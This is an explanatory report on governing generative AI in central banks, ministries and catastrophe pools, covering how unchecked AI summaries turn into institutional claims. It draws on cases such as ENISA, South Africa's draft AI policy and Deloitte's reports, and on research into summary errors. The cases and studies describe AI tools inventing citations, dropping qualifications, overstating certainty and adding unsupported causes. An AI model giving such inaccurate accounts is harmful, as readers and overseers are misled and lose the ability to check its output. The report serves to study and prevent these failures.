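# Governing AI use in systemic risk management: keeping unreviewed model output out of institutional claims

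## What an institutional claim is and how AI output becomes one

Systemic risk is the risk that a loss or failure spreads through a financial system, an economy or the public finances. Analysts at central banks, finance ministries, insurers and catastrophe pools (funds through which insurers or governments share the cost of disasters) estimate such losses and advise on how much capital, reinsurance or reserve money to hold against them. Many of these analysts now use generative AI (systems such as large language models that produce text, code or images in response to instructions) to summarise model results, fill dashboards and draft analyses. The output can reach readers as the institution's own statement before anyone has checked it.

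An institutional claim is a statement that readers may fairly attribute to an institution and act on, whether or not anyone there formally approved it. This is a working definition, not an established legal or regulatory term. A central bank governor's speech is an institutional claim, and so is a chart on the bank's website that nobody in the governor's office has seen, because a bond trader who finds it there has good reason to treat it as the bank's view. A draft that stays on an analyst's screen is not a claim. It can become one on release, which is when it reaches someone outside the team that made it who may rely on it, including a colleague at the same institution.

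Institutions can limit what readers may attribute to them. For example, *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* (Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, includes a note that the views are its authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the BIS. Economists understand such notes. But a dashboard tile has little room for one, and someone who reads a claim second-hand may never see the note that came with it.

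### What systemic risk managers produce

OSFI's *FIFAI II*, the report of an October 2025 workshop that Canada's financial supervisor held with the country's finance ministry and central bank, defines a stable financial system as one that can absorb shocks rather than amplify them. To judge whether a system would do so, analysts watch lending, debt and the ties between firms, and they calculate what a bad event would cost. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose AI models.)

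Much of the work on disasters relies on catastrophe models, which simulate hazards, exposed property and damage to estimate how often losses of a given size occur. A model contains a catalogue of thousands of simulated storms or earthquakes. For each one, it calculates the wind speed or shaking at every property in a portfolio, converts that intensity into damage as a share of the building's value, and applies the insurance terms to arrive at a loss. Analysts rank the simulated years by loss to produce a curve, from which they read figures such as the 1-in-200-year loss, the amount with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any one year.

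A stress test calculates what would happen to a balance sheet or budget under a severe but plausible scenario. A central bank might suppose that unemployment rises by five percentage points and house prices fall by a third, estimate the resulting defaults for each type of loan, and subtract the losses from banks' capital. A finance ministry might estimate what the same recession, together with a bank rescue, would do to public debt. The result applies only if the scenario happens, so it is not a forecast, and it has no probability attached unless someone has separately estimated how likely the scenario is.

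Model risk management is the set of rules and practices an institution uses to validate, approve, monitor and document its quantitative models. Staff keep an inventory of models and record what each one is for. Validators who did not build the model test its theory, data and past performance, and set limits on its use. For example, a model may be suitable for estimating wind damage to houses but not to factories. Validators review the model again when someone changes it or when conditions change. These checks usually do not cover what people or language models later write about the model's results.

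### From data to outside citation

A hypothetical catastrophe pool insures homes against storms along one coast. Its model puts the 1-in-200-year loss at €2.4 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. The table follows the €2.4 billion estimate through seven stages.

| Stage | How the figure reads | What the stage adds | What the stage drops | Who could stop an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Insured values by address, no loss figure yet | Property values at 31 December | Homes that the software cannot locate, 6% of insured value | The data manager, who sees the match rate |
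| Model run | €2,387 million at a yearly probability of 0.5% | Simulated storms, damage assumptions, the modeller's settings | Coastal flooding, which the modeller switched off | The modeller, or a validator if the setting breaches the model's approved use |
| Analyst's table | "1-in-200-year loss, wind only, before reinsurance: €2.4bn (last year €2.1bn)" | A label, last year's figure, a footnote on flooding and missing homes | The run number and the range around the estimate | The analyst, or a colleague who checks the table against the run |
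| AI summary | "The pool's maximum 1-in-200-year loss is €2.4 billion, up 14% because of higher property values" | The word "maximum" and a cause | "Wind only", "before reinsurance" and the footnote | The analyst who asked for the summary |
| Dashboard tile | "Maximum storm loss €2.4bn, +14%" | The pool's logo and an audience across the organisation | The return period | The dashboard's owner, if the tile waits for approval |
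| Board paper | "Reserves and reinsurance of €2.5 billion cover the maximum storm loss of €2.4 billion" | A judgement that the pool is safe | Any sign that the figure came from a model | The paper's author, the chief risk officer who signs it, a director who asks |
| Outside citation | "According to the pool, it can pay for even the worst storm" | A named institution as the authority | The figure itself | A ministry official or journalist who rings the pool |

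The €2.4 billion figure stays the same from the analyst's table to the board paper, so a checker who compared only the digits would pass every version. The problems are in the surrounding text. The board is reassured because it reads the 1-in-200-year figure as a maximum, but losses exceed that figure in one year out of 200 on average. The missing footnote matters just as much. If the homes that the software could not locate resemble the others, including them raises the loss to about €2.54 billion (€2,387 million divided by 0.94), which is more than the pool has, even before flood losses are counted. The stated cause of the difference between the table's two totals is also a guess, because the table did not explain it. The pool may simply have taken on more homes.

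The analyst who asked for the summary is probably the last person to have both the sentence and its source open. The dashboard's owner sees the sentence without the footnote, and the chief risk officer may see only the tile. People later in the chain have more authority to stop the claim but less material to check it against. The claim was released when it reached the dashboard, but the first signature comes later, at the board paper. Once someone outside the pool cites the claim, the pool would have to correct readers it cannot identify.

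### Three routes to release

AI output can go unreviewed in several ways, which differ in whether a reviewer has a chance to act and what the reviewer can compare the output with.

The simplest way for AI output to become an institutional claim is for somebody to copy a summary into a report. That person could check it against the source before pasting it, but the text already reads as finished, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes a check less likely. Once pasted, nothing distinguishes it from sentences a colleague wrote. Araujo and colleagues describe research at the Bank of Italy in which readers with more education and more familiarity with the bank's *Economic Bulletin* tended to prefer summaries written by people. The finding concerns preference, not accuracy, but it is consistent with the worry that readers who know a source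 least are also the least troubled by a machine's account of it.

When a dashboard updates without sign-off, nobody copies the output before it is published. A manager approves the layout and the database query once. Each later refresh publishes new figures and, where a language model writes the captions, new sentences that nobody has read or approved. Araujo and colleagues give the example of the Central Bank of Malaysia, which is deploying a tool that finds series in internal and external statistical databases and plots them. The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it first fetches material from a chosen collection and then uses it to compose an answer. This makes a chart easier to trace to its source, but does not by itself ensure that a person reviews the chart before others read it.

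Agentic AI, meaning generative AI that plans and carries out several steps with tools and limited human direction, leaves less of the process visible to reviewers. An agent can write the code that queries the data, run it, interpret the result and draft the conclusions. A reviewer who would have checked a summary against the analyst's table then has either no table or one produced by the same agent. Even a simple question involves several decisions. In a sample workflow that Araujo and colleagues take from work at the Bank of Thailand and the European Central Bank, a user asks for inflation in Germany and Thailand "last year". The system rewrites the question to specify 2024, splits it by country, and has an agent build the database requests; further agents can judge the response and write the answer. Rewriting the question already involves interpreting it, since a user who meant the latest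 twelve months would want a different number.

The OSFI workshop report says that errors compound when several agents work on one task, and that replicating the agents' decision paths is virtually impossible. If each of five steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 90% of the time. A reviewer who has the agent's code and data can still rerun the code to check whether it yields the reported number, but someone who understands the risk needs to judge whether the code answers the right question.

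### Validating a model and reviewing an output

Validation is an independent test of whether a model suits its purpose. Review is a check of a particular output against its sources by someone who can reject it. Institutions with long experience of model risk management can easily mistake validation for review, because "the figure comes from our validated model" seems to settle any doubt about a sentence containing the figure.

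Even if the invented pool's storm model had passed validation without criticism, the AI summary would still be wrong, because its error was the word "maximum", which the validators never tested. Validation supports only the claim that a run within the approved settings gives an estimate fit for a stated use. A sentence about a model result is true only if it reports the right quantity from the right run, states the conditions under which the figure holds, and draws no conclusion that the figure does not support. Reviewing the summary cannot fix a bad model, whose results are bad evidence even when summarized faithfully.

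An institution could also validate the language model to help it choose a tool. If 98 of 100 summaries in a test were accurate, a manager can estimate how often errors will occur, but still doesn't know whether a particular new summary contains one. A catastrophe model should return the same loss each time if its data, settings and random numbers are fixed, but a language model may describe the same table differently on each request. A reviewer's approval therefore applies only to the wording that was reviewed.

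Araujo and colleagues find that frameworks for systematically assessing the quality of AI-generated output remain limited, particularly for statistical purposes, and that established statistical methods may not reliably catch the errors of opaque models. They conclude from central banks' supervisory projects that people often have to check the answers for accuracy.

### How far institutions use generative AI for this work

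Figures on adoption mix two populations that need separating: authorities that use AI in their own work, and the firms that those authorities supervise.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on answers from 130 central banks and other financial regulators about their own use of AI. Among those for whom the task was relevant, 20% had deployed or were piloting AI for systemic risk monitoring, 15% for impact assessments and scenario modelling, and 13% for stress tests of the financial system as a whole. Most of this use was in pilots, and only 4% had fully deployed AI for systemic risk monitoring. The percentages cover all kinds of AI, including older machine learning, so the share using generative AI for these tasks may be lower.

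In a contribution to the same report, however, World Bank staff describe widespread use of basic generative tools for drafting and summarising among employees of authorities in emerging and developing economies. An authority could therefore truthfully report no AI in its stress testing while its staff paste AI summaries of the results into memos. *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), from the trade publication Central Banking, provides similar evidence from a small sample. Only about a quarter of 35 supervisory authorities reported no AI use, and summarisation was the most common application.

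Financial firms are further along. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 71% of responding firms were adopting generative AI and 52% were adopting agentic AI. For data visualisation, the category closest to dashboards, 75% were at least piloting some form of AI. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance and pensions authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a digest of the results by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 65% used generative AI and another 23% planned to adopt it within three years. Most of the users were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The back-end uses that EIOPA lists, such as extracting data from invoices, drafting contracts and helping with code, are closer to office work than to catastrophe modelling. Only 49% of the companies had a dedicated AI policy, so at least 16% used generative AI without one.

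The evidence on finance ministries consists of individual cases. According to *AI in Government*, on the OECD's AI policy site, ministries have concentrated on predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. Brazil's National Treasury, for instance, cut the time it needs to classify government spending from 1,000 hours to 8. South Korea has run a financial management system called dBrain+ since 2022, and the OECD's *AI in public financial management* describes a module in it that detects financial risks. Neither example involves a language model writing statements about fiscal risk. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) reports on a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Its headline figure covers public servants in general, so it gives no rate for finance ministries.

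## Official reports that carried unchecked AI output

Several public bodies and consultancies have released reports containing errors that an AI system probably introduced and nobody caught. The documented cases involve a cybersecurity agency, a communications ministry and consultants working for governments, among others, and most include citations to sources that do not exist. Researchers call these hallucinations, meaning false content that a language model presents as fluently as true content. None of these institutions was estimating a catastrophe loss or a fiscal risk, but their reports went through the same kinds of drafting and approval as reports that do.

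### ENISA's threat reports

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes a yearly survey of attacks and attackers. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,875 incidents and supported the agency's assessments with footnotes to primary sources. In November 2025, the agency followed it with a report on threats to public administration (ENISA, 2025).

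Both reports contained faulty references. heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Der Spiegel, says that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them, or about 5%, were incorrect. A reporter who posts as hatr identifies that report as the Threat Landscape. A language model had probably composed one of the dead links from the surrounding text, because the link pointed to a supposed Microsoft page with "APT29" in its address. APT29 is a common name for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. Links can also go dead when a website moves its pages.

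Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer, researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found the errors. They became suspicious because some passages seemed inconclusive, and then tried the links. Dietrich said that a single click would have been enough to reveal the problem.

ENISA accepted responsibility for "deficiencies", blamed human error and said it had allowed AI to make minor editorial revisions. According to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*, a second-hand account of the same investigation, the agency said that the editing had accidentally altered the links and that the core content remained valid. This explanation is plausible because a language model asked to polish a paragraph usually writes the whole paragraph out again, including the web addresses, and can change one by mistake. It can change loss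 figures in the same way.

The Threat Landscape had also been through outside review. Boutemeur and colleagues thank national liaison officers, Europe's network of incident response teams and ENISA's private partners for their feedback and validation. If the AI editing came after this review, the reviewers approved an earlier version whose links still worked.

ENISA corrected both reports without mentioning AI. The log on the last page of the Threat Landscape has two entries, from December 2025 and January 2026, both reading "References edited". The agency's 9 January 2026 revision notice for the public administration report refers to broken links and typos. Readers of either corrected version therefore can't tell why the references changed, and have no reason to ask whether the same tool altered anything else.

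In April 2026 the agency adopted an AI policy. The public version (ENISA, 2026) requires people to verify every public report before publication, including its tables, graphs, references and footnotes. Staff must always acknowledge their use of AI and, where applicable, keep the prompts. They may not use AI to draft significant portions of a public document. The policy does not give the 2025 errors as a reason for these rules, though the rules would have covered those errors.

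### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment in March 2026, and the communications ministry published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April. According to a letter from the civil rights group Article One, described by iAfrica, at least six of the 67 sources in the draft's bibliography did not exist. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* reproduces part of the letter. The invented articles have credible authors, volume numbers and page ranges. Some are attributed to real journals, such as *AI & Society*, so checking only that the journal existed would not have caught them.

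News24 investigated the references and reported on 25 April that some of the cited journals were fictitious too. African Insider reports that the department admitted discrepancies but at first said they did not affect the policy's substance. In a statement the next day, carried by SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), the minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed that sources were fictitious, said that this was "not a mere technical issue" and withdrew the whole draft. He also promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

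In the fuller text of the statement in allAfrica's *South Africa*, Malatsi says only that unverified AI-generated citations are the "most plausible explanation" for the false sources in the draft. Some coverage makes this sound more certain. TechnoMag, for example, reports that an internal inquiry confirmed the use of generative AI as the cause.

The formal withdrawal of South Africa's draft AI policy came after the announcement. Cabinet's approval became public on 5 June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and the notice appeared in the Gazette on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The public comment period had ended two days earlier. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi has since promised a new draft by March 2027. iAfrica describes the case as the first in which a government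 formally withdrew an official document over AI hallucinations.

### Deloitte's reports for two governments

When a government publishes a consultant's report, readers may attribute its contents to both the government and the consultant. The consultancy Deloitte produced two such reports in 2025.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. The 237-page report, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and attributed quotes to a federal court judgment that did not contain them (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). A researcher noticed the errors, and the Australian Financial Review reported academics' concerns in August. In a September email to the finance department, quoted by iAfrica,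 Deloitte confirmed that generative AI tools had produced errors in the footnotes and reference list.

Deloitte then supplied a revised version, which the department posted on its website without drawing attention to it. The revision disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that provides OpenAI's language models, and included a statement that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. Deloitte also returned part of its fee.

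Sources disagree about how much Deloitte charged for the report and how much it refunded. Paoli puts the price at $290,000, iAfrica reports a refund of $290,000 out of $440,000, and Raconteur reports a refund of A$440,000. At late-2025 exchange rates, A$440,000 was worth about US$290,000, so both numbers are almost certainly the full fee in two currencies. The refund was partial, so it was less than A$440,000, but none of these sources gives a reliable figure for it.

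The second report was a 526-page health workforce plan written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which released it in May 2025. It credited real researchers with papers they had not written and listed people as co-authors who had never worked together. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor named as an author of one of the papers, said that it did not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. The Independent, a news outlet in the province, published these findings that November.

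Deloitte Canada told Paoli that it stood behind the recommendations, that it was correcting a small number of citations and that it had used AI only to support some citations. It later reissued the report. iAfrica reports that government tender documents now require bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI. The price is better documented than in the Australian case, since records released under an access-to-information request show eight payments totalling just under C$1.6 million. iAfrica's figure of $1.2 million is probably a rough conversion into US dollars.

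Deloitte's assurance that the findings were unaffected is hard to accept in the Canadian case, because The Independent found that the report had used made-up papers to draw conclusions in its cost-effectiveness analyses. An estimate based on a nonexistent paper may still be right, but it is unsupported until someone finds a real source for it or redoes the calculation.

### Other reports

In May 2025, the Trump administration released its Make America Healthy Again report on children's health. According to iAfrica, it cited studies that did not exist and included web addresses containing "oaicite", a marker associated with ChatGPT. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours.

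The large consultancies have also had to correct or withdraw their own published reports. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found that 16 of the 27 citations in an EY Canada report on loyalty-programme fraud referred to nonexistent sources, according to Raconteur. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* reports that KPMG withdrew a report on AI from some of its websites after GPTZero pointed out false case studies about the Swiss bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service. PwC Middle East said that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations" in four reports. GPTZero benefits commercially from such discoveries, but the Financial Times verified its findings about PwC, according to The Irish Times, which carried the story.

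### Two failures without AI

Economists and civil servants published serious errors long before they had language models. Two of those earlier cases are closer to systemic risk management than any of the AI cases, because the errors were in calculations.

*Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, compared economic growth in 20 advanced economies at different levels of public debt and reported that average growth turned slightly negative once debt exceeded 90% of GDP. American and European politicians cited the paper in support of cutting deficits. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the result, so he asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet. He published corrected figures with Michael Ash and Robert Pollin in 2013.

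| Public debt as a share of GDP | Average yearly growth, original | Average yearly growth, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30% to 60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60% to 90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

The best-known mistake was a formula that stopped five rows too early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. On its own, it lowered the growth figure for the most indebted group by only about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the gap came from missing data for some early post-war years and from the way Reinhart and Rogoff averaged the countries. A single bad year in New Zealand, when output fell by 7.6%, counted as much as 19 years of British data. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the formula error and published a correction, but they defended their weighting and denied leaving out data selectively. As they pointed out, growth was still lower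 at high debt in the corrected figures, but the difference between the top two debt groups had shrunk from 2.9 percentage points to 1.0, and the sharp drop at 90% had gone.

The other case began in August 2012, when Britain's Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup had won the contract to run trains on the West Coast main line. Bidders had to offer a loan from their parent company in case a weak economy reduced ticket revenue. Officials calculated the size of the loan with a small stress test, a model of the effect of shocks to GDP. They treated the model's results, which were in constant prices, as if they already included future inflation, so the loan was too small. An inquiry led by the businessman Sam Laidlaw also found that officials had used discretion in setting the amounts, contrary to the guidance they had given bidders.

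Virgin Trains, the losing incumbent, challenged the decision in court. Officials discovered the flaws while preparing the department's defence, and the transport secretary cancelled the competition in October 2012. The department had to repay the bidders' costs, estimated at £40 million. The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review the quality assurance of models in every department. His 2013 review identified more than 500 models that important government business depended on, and led to the guidance known as the Aqua Book.

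### Who found the errors

Outsiders found the errors in all the main AI cases. University researchers tested ENISA's links, campaigners and journalists examined South Africa's bibliography, an academic read Deloitte's Australian report, and a local newsroom examined the Canadian one. This pattern partly reflects which cases become public. An institution that catches a false citation before release has no reason to announce it, so nobody knows how many errors internal reviewers stop. But the cases show that senior approval offers little protection. South Africa's draft went through cabinet, and ministers considering a policy are unlikely to check its references.

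The organisations also tended to describe both the errors and the AI use as minor. ENISA, the South African department and Deloitte all began by defending the substance of their work. They may have been right about much of it, but an institution cannot know this until it has traced each false reference to the statement it was supposed to support, and readers cannot weigh the assurance before then. A minor use of AI can still carry a serious risk. In ENISA's account the tool was used only for editing, and in Deloitte's Canadian account it only helped with citations, yet these uses damaged the references that readers rely on to check the rest of the reports.

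Corrections varied more. South Africa withdrew its draft by public notice, whereas ENISA changed its references and recorded this in a two-word log entry. Neither method reaches everyone who has already quoted the original, and rules for correction have to address that.

### Why a wrong loss figure is harder to see

False citations probably dominate the public record because they are easy to check. Anyone can click a link or search a journal's archive within minutes, and software can do both for thousands of documents at once. Raconteur cites a study in the medical journal The Lancet that found fabricated references in about 57 of every 10,000 biomedical papers by early 2026, twelve times the 2023 rate. No one could produce a comparable count of false loss estimates, because no public archive lists the correct figures.

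The two older cases better show what it takes to find a wrong number. Herndon needed the paper's working spreadsheet, which he got three years after publication. The flaws in the rail model were revealed only because a company with a lot of money at stake went to court. An outsider who doubted a catastrophe pool's 1-in-200-year loss would need the addresses and values of the insured homes, a licence for the storm model and the settings of the run. Even then, a loss that was 10% too low would look much like ordinary disagreement between two reputable models. KPMG's false case studies are an intermediate case. Checking links would not have exposed them, but staff at UBS could have recognised that the account of their bank was untrue.

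As of October 2026, there appears to be no public case of unchecked AI output causing an error in a released catastrophe loss estimate or fiscal stress test. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because few authorities have fully deployed AI for this work, and many of the results go only to boards, reinsurers or supervisors, who have little reason to publicise a mistake. The known cases show only that institutions with money, expertise and formal approval procedures have released AI errors that a single click could have revealed. It is unknown how often they release errors that are harder to find.

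## What AI systems get wrong when they summarise or analyse risk results

AI systems make several kinds of error when they describe or analyse risk results. The table gives a hypothetical example of each, from a catastrophe estimate or a stress test.

| Error | In the source | In the AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | No estimate of flood losses | "Flooding would add about €300 million" |
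| Wrong number or unit | Public debt rises by 4 percentage points, from 60% to 64% of GDP | "Public debt rises by 4%" |
| Dropped qualification | "1-in-200-year loss, wind only, before reinsurance: €2.4bn" | "The 1-in-200-year loss is €2.4 billion" |
| Conclusion wider than the source | Two of eight banks fell short of capital in one recession scenario | "Banks are vulnerable to recessions" |
| Unsupported cause | The loss estimate and property values both rose | "Higher property values raised the loss" |
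| Answer that changes between runs | One set of model results, queried twice | "€2.4 billion" on Monday, "€2.5 billion" on Tuesday |

A single sentence can combine several of these errors. The catastrophe pool's AI summary, for example, dropped "wind only" and added a cause that the table did not give. Distinguishing the errors matters because a check for one, such as comparing digits, may not catch another.

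Researchers have measured such errors mainly on scientific papers, medical records and company accounts. Their results apply only to the models they tested, but *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, estimates that 52.5% of the evaluations' abstracts generalise from particular models to AI as a whole.

### Conclusions wider than the source

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They checked whether the summaries had turned results about particular patients into statements about a whole category, past-tense findings into present-tense ones, or descriptions into recommendations. One abstract concluded that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide had worked better than a placebo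 over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", without mentioning the dose or the time period.

Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. Broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 than in the medical abstracts, depending on the model and prompt. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the full articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

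An instruction to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds of the problem by a factor of 1.9 compared with a plain request for a summary.

Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original wording as the standard, so they counted a broader conclusion as an error even if other evidence supported it. That standard suits risk reporting, where a summary of one scenario should not make claims about others. Their error rates are out of date, because most of the ten models are from 2023 and 2024. The closest tests of 2026 models measure a related fault, changes in how certain a statement sounds.

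### Lost qualifications and false certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and counted how often the new version sounded more or less certain than the original. They used another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge this. Its judgements matched the average opinion of 129 human annotators better than a typical annotator's did, although the annotators often disagreed with one another. The table shows the results for three of the larger models.

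| Model | Science rewritten as news: certainty changed | Science rewritten as news: more certain | Radiology paraphrased: certainty changed | Radiology paraphrased: more certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Most changes made the text more certain, but when GPT-5.4 wrote news about scientific findings, it lowered their certainty about twice as often as it raised it. A risk manager could therefore also receive a firm result presented as tentative. News style explains part of the high rates. Belem and colleagues applied the same measure to news texts that people had written about these findings and found that certainty had changed in 23.9% of the texts, though this was not a controlled comparison. Rates were also lower for whole documents, where five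 smaller models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports.

The errors can accumulate when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With the scientific findings, however, most of the change came in the first rewrite. A loss estimate that passes from a summary to a dashboard caption to a board paper may go through several such rewrites.

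Clinical summaries lean more strongly towards certainty. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b preserved uncertainty in 43% to 46% of cases under a plain prompt. A more guarded prompt raised this to between 56% and 63%. Belem and colleagues also got a partial improvement by instructing models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve certainty. This cut the share of changed sentences from 64.3% to 41.9% in news writing and from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrasing. Warnings thus helped these newer models more than most of those that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, but many errors remain.

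Models also have trouble choosing words for probabilities. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions, some of them about floods, and asked for a label such as "likely" or "very unlikely". The models usually gave the same label to the same numbers, but the order of the labels did not reliably follow the order of the numbers. They did worse when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Supplying the summary statistics did not solve the problem, so the errors probably arise when the models turn numbers into words. Most of the nine models were small, but GPT-5.4 was also tested. A caption can avoid this problem by stating the 0.5% yearly probability.

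Nobody has established why models alter certainty. Belem and colleagues found that neither shorter output nor a model's apparent agreement with the claim fully explained it. Models may have learned the conventions of each genre, such as the confident tone of science journalism. Training models on human ratings may also be a cause, because raters may prefer decisive answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the same cause for over-general conclusions, but neither study tested it.

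The two studies had different results for temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more changes in certainty at zero than at their usual setting. A low temperature may therefore reduce one fault while increasing the other.

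### Invented and unsupported content

A language model writes text using learned patterns of what is likely to come next. This process does not by itself tie statements to sources, so the model can fill gaps with plausible but unsupported claims.

Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, had models summarise more than 7,700 articles in late 2025. Its detector found unsupported content in 3.3% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the best performer. The rate was above 10% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models made more errors on longer, more complex articles. Stronger models may have done worse than the small Flash-Lite because they reason more and add more inferences of their own, which this test does not allow.

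Current models do better when a document lacks the requested figure, but their results vary. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, used 204 questions to test whether models invented evidence for a metric missing from a long document. GPT-5.5 avoided this in 98.1% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81.4%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 100% when working as an agent. The catastrophe pool would risk this error if someone asked a model for the flood loss in a report that covered only wind.

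People still write more faithful summaries than recent models do. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models on five collections of texts. Human raters, who did not know which was which, preferred the human version in 66% to 90% of paired comparisons. On a five-point scale, the human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points in faithfulness and informativeness, but GPT and Claude led by 0.13 to 0.25 points in coherence. The human advantage in accuracy was clearest for claims that required reasoning or synthesis. Good writing in a summary is therefore weak evidence that the summary is accurate.

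### Misread tables and units

Filling in a table is harder for a model than looking up one figure. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026), a test on company accounts, Gemini retrieved certain figures with 100% accuracy when asked for one at a time. When it filled in a table with several measures, it repeatedly took values from a neighbouring column, such as the opening balance. Small models also failed to convert amounts into the requested unit of 10,000 yuan.

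An AI system can easily take a number from the wrong column of a catastrophe loss table. These tables often put the largest single loss in a year beside the total for all events in that year, and show both before and after reinsurance. The wrong number is usually plausible in size, and a reviewer who searches for it in the source will find it. An accuracy rate measured on single questions may also overstate how well a model would fill a dashboard with dozens of tiles.

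*Fin-RATE* (2026), a test on American company filings, lists other errors that could easily occur in risk tables, including using the wrong period or company and reporting a ratio as an absolute amount. A model may also apply the wrong formula to the right inputs.

A second language model used to look for such errors may miss them too. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models can find mistakes in financial documents, such as a sentence on passenger growth that contradicts a table elsewhere in the report, and recent models still struggled.

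### Causes the source does not give

A correlation between two quantities can have several causal explanations. The data show that one causes the other only if this is true under every explanation that fits them. Models did poorly at this kind of reasoning in early tests, which are now out of date. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which they performed close to chance.

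Models have since improved. Sun, Nogueira and Verchere (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, tested Qwen3.5-27B on a benchmark of such problems. With explicit instructions for a standard method, it scored 77.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The score rose to 86.5 when the model first recorded, in a fixed format, which causal directions could be determined from the data and which could not, then checked the claim against that record. Using a second round of free-text analysis instead produced a lower score than the original instructions. According to Sun and colleagues, models that reason in free text often lose track of the possible explanations and base their answers on a few local links.

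Unlike a benchmark problem, a risk table rarely contains everything needed to answer a question about it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a careful answer in that situation should state that the evidence does not show a cause, identify the specific factors that stand in the way, and propose a way to find out. For the pool's 14% rise, a language model's answer could note that the storm model may have changed and suggest running last year's portfolio through this year's version.

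### Analyses that change between runs

An agent's analysis can vary even when the data and the question stay the same. The model's choice of words is partly random, and the agent also chooses which records to exclude, how to define a variable and which method to use. A different choice early on can change the rest of the analysis.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports tests in which agents attempted each of 50 tasks five times. They passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of those every time. A benchmark that ran each task once could have counted any of the 24 as a success.

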